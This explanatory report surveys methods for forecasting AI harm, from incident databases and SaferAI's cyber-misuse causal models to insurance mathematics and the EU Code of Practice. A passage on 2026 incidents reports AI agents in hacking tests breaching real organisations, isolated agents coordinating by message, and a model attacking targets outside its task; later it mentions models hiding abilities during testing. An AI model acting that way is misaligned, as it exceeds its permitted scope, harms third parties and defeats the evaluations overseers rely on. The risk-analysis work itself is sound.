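*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with what models can do. This is evidence against using model capability, which researchers measure constantly, to improve projections of harm.

She first studied more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and identified six ways harm came about. In three, somebody intends harm: the developer designs a harmful system, a user misuses a harmless one, or an attacker hacks it. In the other three, the system fails, the people supervising it fail, or a working system does damage because it doesn't suit its setting. She then checked the categories on a random sample of 200 incidents. System failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other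 cause.

Many of her examples involve harm from simple systems. A testing company used voice-recognition software to catch people who had sent someone else to sit their English exam. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, yet staff confirmed more than half of the tests as invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. In Chicago, a system that listens for gunshots sent police out about 70 times a day, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called for help.

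These cases show that weak systems can do serious damage. They don't establish how capability correlates with harm, because Hoffmann did not score each system's capability or adjust the incident counts for how much each system was used. Simple systems have been in wide use for longer, so they would account for much of the database even if each use of a powerful model were far more dangerous. She also warns that the database reflects what journalists find interesting. Her finding is a good reason not to use a capability score as a forecast of harm, but it is weak evidence about how harm changes when capability rises and everything else stays the same.

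### The agent incidents of 2026

The incidents after her study involved some of the most capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had also probed American government websites.

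Capability clearly mattered in these break-ins, since a model has to be able to hack to break into a company. This is evidence against a weak link between capability and harm, at least for this kind of harm. But the break-ins give some support to Hoffmann's other argument, that a system's context and governance matter more than its power. The agents reached real targets because the barriers around the tests failed, and equally capable agents behind better barriers would have done less damage.

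The UK's AI Security Institute came closer to isolating the model's contribution by running two models in the same simulated network. The Next Web (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Capability may not explain the whole difference, because the models could also differ in how readily they exceed instructions. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol, so a model's rate in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

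These cases are also hard to count. The simulated attacks harmed nobody, so they are evidence of a hazard and don't belong in a count of incidents. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that misbehaved. Counting it as one is safer for a forecast because the agents shared a model, a test and a message board, so whatever made one misbehave could have the same effect on the rest.

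That leaves very few events. Three independent break-ins in a year would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with any average rate from about 0.6 to 8.8 a year. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because the companies responded. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic halted outside hacking tests. Better barriers would lower the rate, while more numerous and more capable agents would raise it, and three events are too few to show which effect is stronger.

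### Harms that are not events

In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) call their database's definition of an incident "eventy" because a risk qualifies only once it becomes an event. Two years after its launch, the database had a backlog of submissions that did not meet the criteria, and it now files such submissions separately as "issues".

Slow harms seldom produce a distinct event to record. Hoffmann's examples are AI's energy use, students who rely on AI too much, and AI companions that damage people's relationships. Suppose a million pupils each learn slightly less because a chatbot writes their essays. To record this as an incident, an editor would need a date, a victim and a harm that would probably not have happened without the AI. No single pupil's marks could show whether the harm would have happened anyway, even if the average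 loss across all the pupils were large and real.

The loss statistics have the same gap for a different reason. The FBI adds up the losses reported by people who know that someone has cheated them. A person who has gradually come to depend on a chatbot for every decision has lost no money and has no crime to report. A projection from either kind of record therefore stays close to zero for these harms, however fast they grow. Forecasting them requires measurements that don't depend on complaints, such as repeated tests of pupils or surveys of loneliness.

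## Causal models that follow a hazard to its harm

When there are too few past incidents to extrapolate from, a forecaster can break the route from a hazard to a harm into steps, estimate each step and combine the estimates. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries also adopted it. Its use on AI is recent, and most of the input numbers still come from judgement.

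### Trees and networks

A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the harm is the theft of a company's customer records, which requires a criminal to get into the network and then copy the data. Tricking an employee gets the criminal in 30% of the time, and exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time. If the criminal tries both and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If copying the data then works half the time, the theft succeeds 22% of the time.

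An *event tree* runs forwards from one event, such as an employee clicking on a malicious link, and branches at each defence according to whether it holds. Each branch ends in an outcome, from no damage to a major theft.

Simple trees give the wrong probability when several steps share a cause. Suppose an attack has three steps. Half of all attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, and the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average chance of passing any one step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But skilled attackers complete all three steps 72.9% of the time and the others do so 0.1% of the time, so the true average chance of completing the attack is 36.5%.

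A *Bayesian network* can represent the shared cause. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. Here an arrow would run from the attacker's skill to each step. Forecasters can also update the probabilities as they observe events. Once an attacker has passed the first step, the chance that they are skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and their chance of passing the next step rises to 82%.

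### Four numbers for one kind of attack

SaferAI, a non-profit group that works on AI risk management, has published the most detailed method of this kind for AI. Murray and colleagues, who developed it there, describe the yearly harm from one kind of attack with four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, 100 attackers each try five times a year, making 500 attempts. If 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

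*Uplift* is how much using AI increases a person's or group's ability to do something. Suppose AI raises each of the four factors by 50%. Then 150 attackers make 1,125 attempts, 3% of them succeed, and each success costs $1.5 million. The expected loss is about $50.6 million, five times the original figure. A test that measured only the chance of success would have found a 1.5-fold uplift.

### The six steps

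In SaferAI's method, modellers first choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of these yield about 560 combinations for cyberattacks, too many to model. The modellers drop unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and prefer attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to help with.

They then divide each scenario into the four factors and split the chance of success into steps. Finer steps are easier to match to a specific AI skill. But with every split, the modeller has to name specific routes and so leaves others out. An expert who is asked whether a state's hackers could get into a network can draw on everything they know about how such hackers work, including methods that nobody has listed.

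In the third step, the modellers estimate a baseline without AI from incident reports, past cases and industry statistics, and an expert reviews it. To test whether reviewers check the numbers, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the rationales to match. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it involved one person who knew that some values might be false, and he called one inflated figure only "a little high". The original rationales for those three probabilities also included a warning that the source material was weak.

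In the fourth step, the modellers choose measurements of AI systems that could indicate uplift. In practice they use benchmarks, because trials with people are slow, expensive and soon outdated.

The fifth step links benchmark scores to the factors. Experts consider an imaginary model that reliably solves tasks up to a certain difficulty and fails most harder ones. They estimate, for example, how often a criminal group with full access to that model could write working malware. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence in the range. The group discusses the answers, and everyone estimates again without having to agree.

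Finally, a computer combines the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. It picks a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the total is.

### How uncertain ranges combine

Suppose that each factor in the invented example has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of its central value. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the simulated loss has a 90% chance of falling between $2.5 million and $40 million. If the four estimates are instead all too high or too low together, the range widens to between about $0.6 million and $160 million.

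If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average harm is about $14 million when they are independent and $41 million when they move together. Assuming independence when factors multiply one another can therefore lower the average harm as well as narrow the range.

SaferAI's simulation addresses part of this problem. In each round, it takes every factor from the same expert, so someone who thinks AI helps criminals everywhere contributes uniformly high values. But the simulation still treats errors within one expert's answers as independent.

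### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. They compared a baseline without useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and an AI that could solve every task in the chosen benchmarks. The table shows the direction of change from the baseline to the October 2025 AI.

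| Attack | Attacker | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | One amateur | Largest increase |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people | Increase |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Increase |
| Flooding a company's website with traffic | About ten professionals | Increase |
| Ransomware against a small firm | About ten professionals | Increase |
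| Ransomware against a large firm | About ten professionals | Decrease |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | State-level team | Increase |
| Sabotage of a major power company | State-level team | Increase |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top state unit | Decrease |

Expected losses rose further with the AI that could solve every benchmark task. The estimates for the major power company were based on the reasoning that current AI could not yet help with sophisticated break-ins, but that this more capable AI probably could.

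No single factor explained the increases. The number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage per attack each mattered a lot in some models and little in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. AI raised the chance of success most at the steps of getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Weaker attackers did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

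The benchmarks fit some of these attacks poorly. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. Neither tests how well a model deceives people, which is central to phishing, the attack with the largest estimated increase. That estimate therefore depends on a guess about how skill at hacking relates to skill at writing persuasive emails.

### Who made the estimates

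Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine causal models, ransomware against a small firm. The researchers invited 43 people and nine accepted. Each had to give 50 estimates with reasons, then revise them. For the other eight causal models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers. The study also used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to represent the best current AI, so the language model was partly estimating how much a model like itself would help criminals.

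Human experts and a language model both made estimates for the ransomware model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the experts' figure for total uplift was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

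Murray and colleagues reply that the language model resembled the more cautious human experts, and that its speed and low cost allow far more estimates than people could make. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Still, the comparison casts doubt on the study's finding that the number of attempts seems unimportant. The language model gave low estimates for quantities like this one, so the finding may partly reflect the use of a model to make the estimates.

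The two decreases in the table are doubtful for a different reason. The language model predicted that some AI tools would mislead attackers or slow them down, but it also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average on their own. The method calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline damage has a most likely value of $2 million, with limits of $1 million and $33 million. Its average is $7 million. If the language model then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to $3 million, with limits of $1 million and $5 million, the average falls to $3 million even though the most likely damage has increased.

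The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a value for AI-assisted attacks that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

### Independence between steps

Steps in an attack are not independent, as the example of skilled and unskilled attackers showed, and this is a common objection to multiplying their probabilities. SaferAI's modellers reply that they don't assume full independence. They ask experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and multiplying these conditional probabilities is valid.

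In the earlier example, the conditional probabilities are 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to the correct total of 36.5%. An expert who considers only the previous step, and forgets that the attacker has also passed the ones before it, would put the last probability at 82% and the total at 33.6%, a fairly small error. Ignoring all the previous steps would lead to the much larger error in the earlier example.

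The models' treatment of links between the main factors is harder to defend. If AI makes an attack succeed more often, more criminals will probably attempt it, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their risk models omit this connection. The risk estimates also share a dependence on benchmark scores. If AI systems hide their abilities during testing, or testers fail to bring them out, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if their risk models included it.

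### False precision

Small errors in the estimated probability of each step can compound. An attack with 12 steps that each succeed 90% of the time works in 28% of cases. If the true figure for each step is 80%, the attack works in 7% of cases, about a quarter as often. Few experts could confidently tell a 90% chance from an 80% chance.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue that publishing the numbers lets critics see exactly where they disagree, which a phrase such as "significant uplift" does not. This is a good argument for publishing the individual estimates, though people can still quote a single total without its warnings.

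Numerical predictions also make it possible to test a model. One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the average criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's files. Security companies should be able to see such an increase. It would be hard to attribute to AI, because AI, attackers and defences all change at the same time, but if there were no increase, that would be evidence against the model.

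The simulated range shows uncertainty about the average loss, but it is easy to misread as how much losses vary from year to year. In the invented example, even if all four factors were known exactly and the average was about ten successful attacks a year, anything from 4 to 17 in a given year would be unremarkable. Rare, very large losses widen the gap between the simulated range and the yearly variation, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling them separately, as insurers do.

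### What the scenarios leave out

A Bayesian network of this kind would normally include an allowance for routes to harm that the modellers left out. SaferAI's models set this allowance to zero for simplicity, so a new route to the same harm adds nothing to the total. The choice of scenarios also favours kinds of attack that have happened before. None of the nine models covers an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program, for example. Murray and colleagues reply that such attacks are probably a small part of the danger over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for a one-year estimate, but less so the longer the forecast runs.

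Other omissions make the estimates too high. The cyber models assume that every attacker can use the AI without restrictions, although safeguards stop some of them. They also leave out improvements in defences, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new tools sooner. Some omissions raise the total and others lower it, so the nine models could either overestimate or underestimate the harm.

The method's claimed scope excludes diffuse harms that cascade over time. The method needs an attacker or other actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm at the end. A gradual loss of human influence has none of these in a clear form, and its effects feed back into its causes, whereas the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. The method is also harder to apply to an AI that escapes human control, because there is no past rate of such events to use as a baseline.

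### Bands instead of exact probabilities

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept much less precision for wider coverage. Their framework starts from the AI system rather than from known attacks. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, then trace how each might lead to harm, including harm that spreads through society. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

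Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten or more. To estimate likelihood, the framework multiplies the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does. Suppose the first is between 10% and 100%, the second between 1% and 10%, and the third between 0.1% and 1%. The likelihood of harm is then between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator could use that range to rule out a risk of 1%, but not to determine whether the risk exceeds one in 100,000.

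Wisakanto and colleagues argue that exact figures would be misleading because AI cannot be divided into parts with known failure rates, as a power grid can. It can also fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. This objection is weaker against SaferAI's cyber models, because they follow the attacker's steps, which are well known after decades of hacking, rather than the AI's internal workings. It is stronger for risks where the AI itself is the actor.

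Murray and colleagues warn that a systematic search like the one Wisakanto's team proposes may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, but their own method produced only nine, which cover just part of cybercrime. A sensible compromise would be to search widely using bands and model in detail only the paths that might matter most.

### A measured uplift in biology

A randomised trial can replace some expert guesses about uplift with a measurement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one in which 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

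The trial found no statistically significant difference in its main outcome. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) of those without. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

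A causal model could use that range directly. If an attack had three such steps and the same multiplier applied to each, AI would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.7, with a range from 0.4 to 18. Entering "no effect" because the main result was null would discard most of this uncertainty, while entering only the estimate of 1.4 would treat the increase as certain.

The trial also measures only one step on the way to harm. It does not show how many people would want to build a dangerous virus, whether they could obtain the materials or how far an outbreak would spread. Experts forecasting AI-enabled epidemics have to judge all of these together. More capable models have appeared since mid-2025, so the result is better evidence about older models than about current ones.

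### From one year to several

SaferAI chose a static network, one in which nothing changes with time, because its estimates cover a single year. Multiplying a yearly estimate by five would assume that AI, attackers and defences all stand still. A forecast for several years needs a path for each of them:

- *Capability* determines how much AI helps an attacker who can use it fully. The models link harm to benchmark scores, so the forecaster must predict when AI will reach each score. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and the best score in the study's comparison of October 2025 was 55%. Once AI solves all of a benchmark, the score can no longer register further progress.
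- *Access* is the share of attackers who can use that capability. It can jump when someone publishes a way around the safeguards or releases a similar model that anyone can download.
- *Attackers* may grow in number as attacks become easier, or fall after arrests.
- *Defences* may improve as companies repair old flaws and use AI to find new ones.

The example below begins with the same invented loss of $10 million a year without AI. Full use of AI would multiply the loss by 2 in the first year, 3 in the second and so on up to 6 in the fifth. The share of attackers with access to AI rises from 20% to 100% in equal steps. The loss in the first year is therefore 10 × (1 + 0.2 × 1), or $12 million. The last column shows the loss minus what it would have been without AI on the same path for attackers and defences. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

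| Attackers and defences | First year | Fifth year | Five-year total | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 60 | 160 | 110 |
| Better defences cut losses by 10% a year | 12 | 39 | 121 | 80 |
| The same defences, but 10% more attackers each year | 12 | 58 | 156 | 107 |
| Better defences cut losses by 30% a year | 12 | 14 | 67 | 39 |

Repeating the first year's estimate five times gives $60 million, less than any row of the table.

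The simulation also has to change so that each round draws one path covering all five years, because fast progress in one year usually means more capable AI in every later year. If it drew each year separately, good and bad years would cancel out and the five-year total would look much more certain than it is.

Ransom payments can fund more attacks, and a costly attack can persuade other companies to improve their defences. To represent this feedback, a network would need a separate copy of each factor for each year, with arrows from one year to the next. Engineers have methods for this, but Murray and colleagues note that the numbers these methods require are rarely available.

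### What the European Union asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks providers of the most capable models to do some of this work. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a provider that signs the Code's safety chapter must develop scenarios, model them with at least state-of-the-art methods, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a number, a band or a verbal description, so a provider can comply without building models as detailed as SaferAI's.

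Signatories must also define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions. Someone could later score these forecasts if the company or the regulator keeps a record of them and the definitions of the tiers stay fixed.

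Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act, which have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The required dates concern only capability, one of the four paths. Even if a provider correctly predicts that its models will reach a higher tier in March 2028, the regulator could still have no estimate of how many attackers will have access to them or how well defences will work.

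## Insurance models for losses without precedent

Causal models such as SaferAI's mostly estimate the loss in an average year. An insurer also needs to know how large losses could be in a very bad year, because it must be able to pay all the claims that arrive together. Several researchers have tried to apply insurance mathematics to AI harms that have never happened.

### Adding up losses over time

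Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, begin with a standard insurance model, the *compound Poisson process*. Loss events arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, and each brings a loss of random size *Z*. If *n* events happen to occur in *t* years, the total loss is

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

If the average loss per event is *m*, the expected total loss is *λ* × *t* × *m*. With two events a year averaging $5 million each, the expected loss is $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years.

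This calculation assumes that the rate and the distribution of losses stay constant. If either changes, the forecaster has to integrate the rate times the average loss over the period, ∫*λ*(*t*)*m*(*t*)d*t*. In the example, if the number of events grew by 20% a year, the five-year total would be about $74 million. If the average loss also grew by 20% a year, the total would be about $118 million.

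AI incidents may be becoming both more frequent and more expensive. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by a company that sells AI insurance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Use grew much faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They also argue that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, while in 2025 a solar company sued Google over false AI search results that it blamed for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. They acknowledge that their incident data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and a few lawsuits are weak evidence about the average loss. But if both trends are real, expected losses are more than doubling each year, even though each use is less likely to cause an incident.

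The average also doesn't show how much losses vary. A hundred losses a year of $100,000 and a loss of $1 billion once a century both average $10 million a year. The standard deviation, a measure of how much annual losses vary around the average, is $1 million in the first case and $100 million in the second. An insurer needs far more capital to cover the second risk, which makes the insurance more expensive.

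Insurers usually estimate *λ* by dividing the number of past events by the years of observation, and *m* by averaging the past losses. Their product is total past losses divided by the years of observation, which is zero if no event of that kind has happened, however dangerous the technology may be.

### Many claims from one cause

Insurers call many losses from one cause *accumulation*. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, about 10 firms have one in a typical year, and 100 almost never do. With $20 million in reserve, the insurer could pay every claim in all but about one year in 600.

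Now suppose that all the firms rely on the same model, which has a 1% chance of failing each year and would cause every firm to fail if it did. The expected number of firm failures each year is still 10, but the insurer would need $1 billion to pay the claims in a year when the model failed. It would also have a 90% chance of seeing no claims in its first ten years, and might conclude that the risk was negligible.

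According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. If the 1,000 firms were split evenly among three models that failed independently, a year with at least 333 failures would be about three times as likely as if they all used one model. But a year in which all 1,000 firms failed would be much rarer, occurring only once in a million years.

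The benefit disappears if products from different vendors use the same underlying model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers' own software. If several insurers use one language model to read claims, they could all make the same mistake, such as treating a threat of legal action as a lawsuit already filed. They could then misjudge their losses at the same time, when they most need one another's capacity. The paper suggests measuring this effect by comparing predictions from a shared model with those from separately trained models for the same insured properties and storms.

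### Modelling the links with copulas

Most real groups of firms are neither fully independent nor certain to fail together. A *copula* is a function that describes how several quantities move together, separately from how each behaves alone. A result called Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution can be written in this form:

*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *C*(*F*₁(*x*₁), …, *F*ₙ(*x*ₙ))

Here *F* is the chance that every loss is at or below its stated level, *F*₁ to *F*ₙ are the corresponding chances for each loss alone, and *C* is the copula. A forecaster can therefore estimate each kind of loss from its own data and choose the copula separately.

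The *Gaussian copula*, a common choice, in effect gives each of the 1,000 firms a hidden score from a bell curve. The score combines the firm's own luck with luck that all the firms share, and the firm fails if its score is in the lowest 1%. The *t-copula* also multiplies all the scores each year by one random factor, so in some years every score is more extreme. In the table, both copulas have a correlation of 0.2 between the scores of any two firms, and the t-copula has four degrees of freedom, which makes extreme years fairly common. Every row has an expected 10 failures a year.

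| How the failures are linked | Chance of 100 or more in a year | Chance of 500 or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Gaussian copula | 0.4% | One in ten million |
| t-copula | 2.7% | One in 1,800 |
| Three models, each used by a third of firms | 3% | One in 3,400 |
| One model used by all firms | 1% | 1% |

With the same correlation, the t-copula makes 500 failures about 5,000 times as likely as the Gaussian copula does. Measuring the correlation between firms is therefore not enough to estimate the worst losses. An insurer would need records of very bad years to choose between the copulas, and no such records exist yet for AI.

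### Borrowing losses from similar processes

When a new technology has no loss record, a forecaster can start with the record of something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls the result a *lookalike distribution* and describes two ways to build one.

One method starts with a known distribution, such as how long ordinary warehouse machines take to pick items, and adds a small chance of a much worse outcome. If that chance is 2%, the new distribution gives 98% of the weight to the old one and 2% to a distribution with very large values. A second method assumes that AI initially performs like the system it replaces. As data on the AI arrive, the forecaster refits the distribution and tests whether its general shape is still right.

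Perrier applied the idea to an imaginary delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Without AI, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 15%, picking takes 10 units of time on average, and delivery takes about 3. In the partly automated version, a robot cuts the usual picking time to 8 but occasionally fails badly. In the fully automated version, AI does all three jobs, usually better but with a small chance of an extreme failure in each.

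The results come from many Monte Carlo simulations of each version. One set of runs linked the stages with a Gaussian copula. The other used a *Markov chain*, in which each stage moves between states such as working, minor failure and major failure with fixed probabilities. In the table, one run in 20 exceeds the "95% level", and the last column is the average of those runs. The two methods use different scales, so results are comparable only within each method.

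| Method | Use of AI | Average | 95% level | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula | Picking only | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Copula | All stages | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain | Picking only | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain | All stages | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the copula runs, full use of AI lowered the 95% level by more than a quarter but made the worst 5% of outcomes about 25% worse on average. A company that tracked only the 95% level would have thought its risk had fallen.

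Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average outcome but makes extreme losses worse. Only the copula results fit this conclusion, because the average rose with AI in the Markov chain. Both sets of inputs were hypothetical. Perrier assumed the rare severe failures, so the simulation can't be evidence that real AI systems have them.

The simulation gives the AI forecaster a 2% chance of an "extreme" error with an average size of 3.7, but its ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the extreme errors are usually smaller than the ordinary ones. The copula version also seems to add the forecast error, a percentage, to the picking and delivery times, so a forecast that was far too low would cancel out a slow delivery. The simulation still demonstrates the method clearly, but its numbers don't apply to a real warehouse.

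### When a borrowed distribution misleads

A borrowed distribution is most useful for ordinary losses with a close equivalent. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong price, the mistake probably costs the company about as much as it would if an employee had made it. The comparison is weaker for losses that hit many companies at once. Trout and colleagues point out that employees also fall for tricks, but no single update can change how all employees think. A distribution of losses from human error would therefore be a poor guide to the losses from a bad update that reaches every copy of an AI model.

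Refitting corrects estimates of common failures long before estimates of rare ones, because a small sample usually contains no rare failures. The borrowed distribution could therefore pass a test of fit while missing the loss that matters most. Waiting for more data, the usual remedy, may not help if the system changes quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task AI agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, so data from the first month might describe a very different system from the one in use at the end.

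### Scenarios for underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a method for events with no close equivalent. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Records of past losses cover only the first group. The method is to keep moving events from the third group into the second, then estimate how likely and costly they are.

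In each round, an agency writes one detailed story of a catastrophe and gives it to a separate group of underwriters, the people who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price. The underwriters estimate the chance of the event over a stated period and the loss if it happens. The agency combines these estimates with those for catastrophes that have already occurred and publishes the result. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers to it.

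The paper calls the combined figure the *process-knowable risk estimate*. For one observed and one imagined kind of event, the expected yearly loss from catastrophes is

*λ*(observed) × *m*(observed) + *λ*(imagined) × *m*(imagined)

Suppose the observed events cost $10 million a year on average, and underwriters think that an imagined $2 billion disaster has a one-in-200 chance of happening each year. The disaster adds $10 million to the expected annual loss, for a total of $20 million. An analyst who relied on casual speculation and identified only 30% of that added risk would estimate $13 million. Neither estimate includes events that nobody has imagined, so even the higher figure could be too low.

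Carpenter and colleagues separate the story writers from the underwriters because people who write frightening stories may come to believe them. Underwriters who didn't write a story can judge it far-fetched and give it a very low probability. The separation helps only if the underwriters are more sceptical than the writers. If both groups are anxious, one inflated estimate could push the total above a level at which a regulator bans a product. The paper shows that this is more likely in the early rounds, when there are fewer other estimates to dilute it.

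The paper's mathematical case for speculation is weaker than it looks. It measures the error of an analyst who doesn't speculate against the underwriters' estimate instead of the true losses, and it assumes that the underwriters' mistakes about the size of losses average out to zero. In the example, suppose the true cost of the imagined disaster is $10 million a year but the underwriters put it at $100 million. Their total would be $110 million, which is $90 million too high, while an analyst who ignored the disaster would be only $10 million too low. Adding scenarios improves the forecast only when their estimates are reasonably good.

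Adding up the scenarios can also count the same danger more than once. If underwriters read a story about an attack in one city and estimate the chance of any similar attack, ten stories about ten cities could multiply the estimated risk by ten. The paper acknowledges that the events must be separate for the sum to be valid, but it is hard to tell whether underwriters are pricing only the story they read or every similar event.

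### The Atlanta car bomb

The proposal is modeled on American terrorism insurance. In its 2024 survey, the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specified the explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium in the car and the direction of the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical costs.

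The detail is useful because an insurer can look up which buildings it covers near that corner and calculate what it would owe. But Carpenter and colleagues note that the exercise mainly covered the size of the loss. It left out the chance of an attack, so it is a precedent for only half of their proposal.

Insurers would find even the size of the loss harder to estimate for AI, because they have no record of which clients depend on which model. Much of their exposure comes from older policies that neither include nor exclude AI, which the industry calls "silent" cover. To get a useful loss estimate from a scenario in which a model fails, insurers would first have to ask their clients which models they use and what would stop working without them.

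### Whether anyone can price an imagined event

The history of nuclear power lends some support to insurers' judgement. Trout and colleagues report that early insurers, who had very little data, estimated about one serious reactor incident per 400 reactor-years. A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report from the period had estimated one per 20,000. With 100 reactors, the insurers' rate implies an incident every four years on average and the government's rate one every 200 years, so experience could soon show which was closer.

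This is one success, chosen by people who argue that insurers can do the same for AI. It is a favourable case because the rate was high enough to check. If underwriters put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at one in 500, decades without one would barely distinguish that estimate from one in 5,000. Carpenter and colleagues accept that imagined losses cannot be checked against reality. They also warn that real attacks may come in clusters after someone finds a new method, and that a misaligned AI might choose harms that people had not imagined.

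These exercises seem more reliable for estimating the size of a loss than its probability. Physical damage, lost sales and medical bills have known costs once the scenario is specific enough, but insurers' estimates of the scenario's probability are still expert opinion.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Real policies could provide another kind of evidence, since insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, they claimed to cover the threat in about half of cases, excluded it in a fifth and were unclear in the rest. The study relied on public materials, often marketing, so the actual cover is probably narrower.

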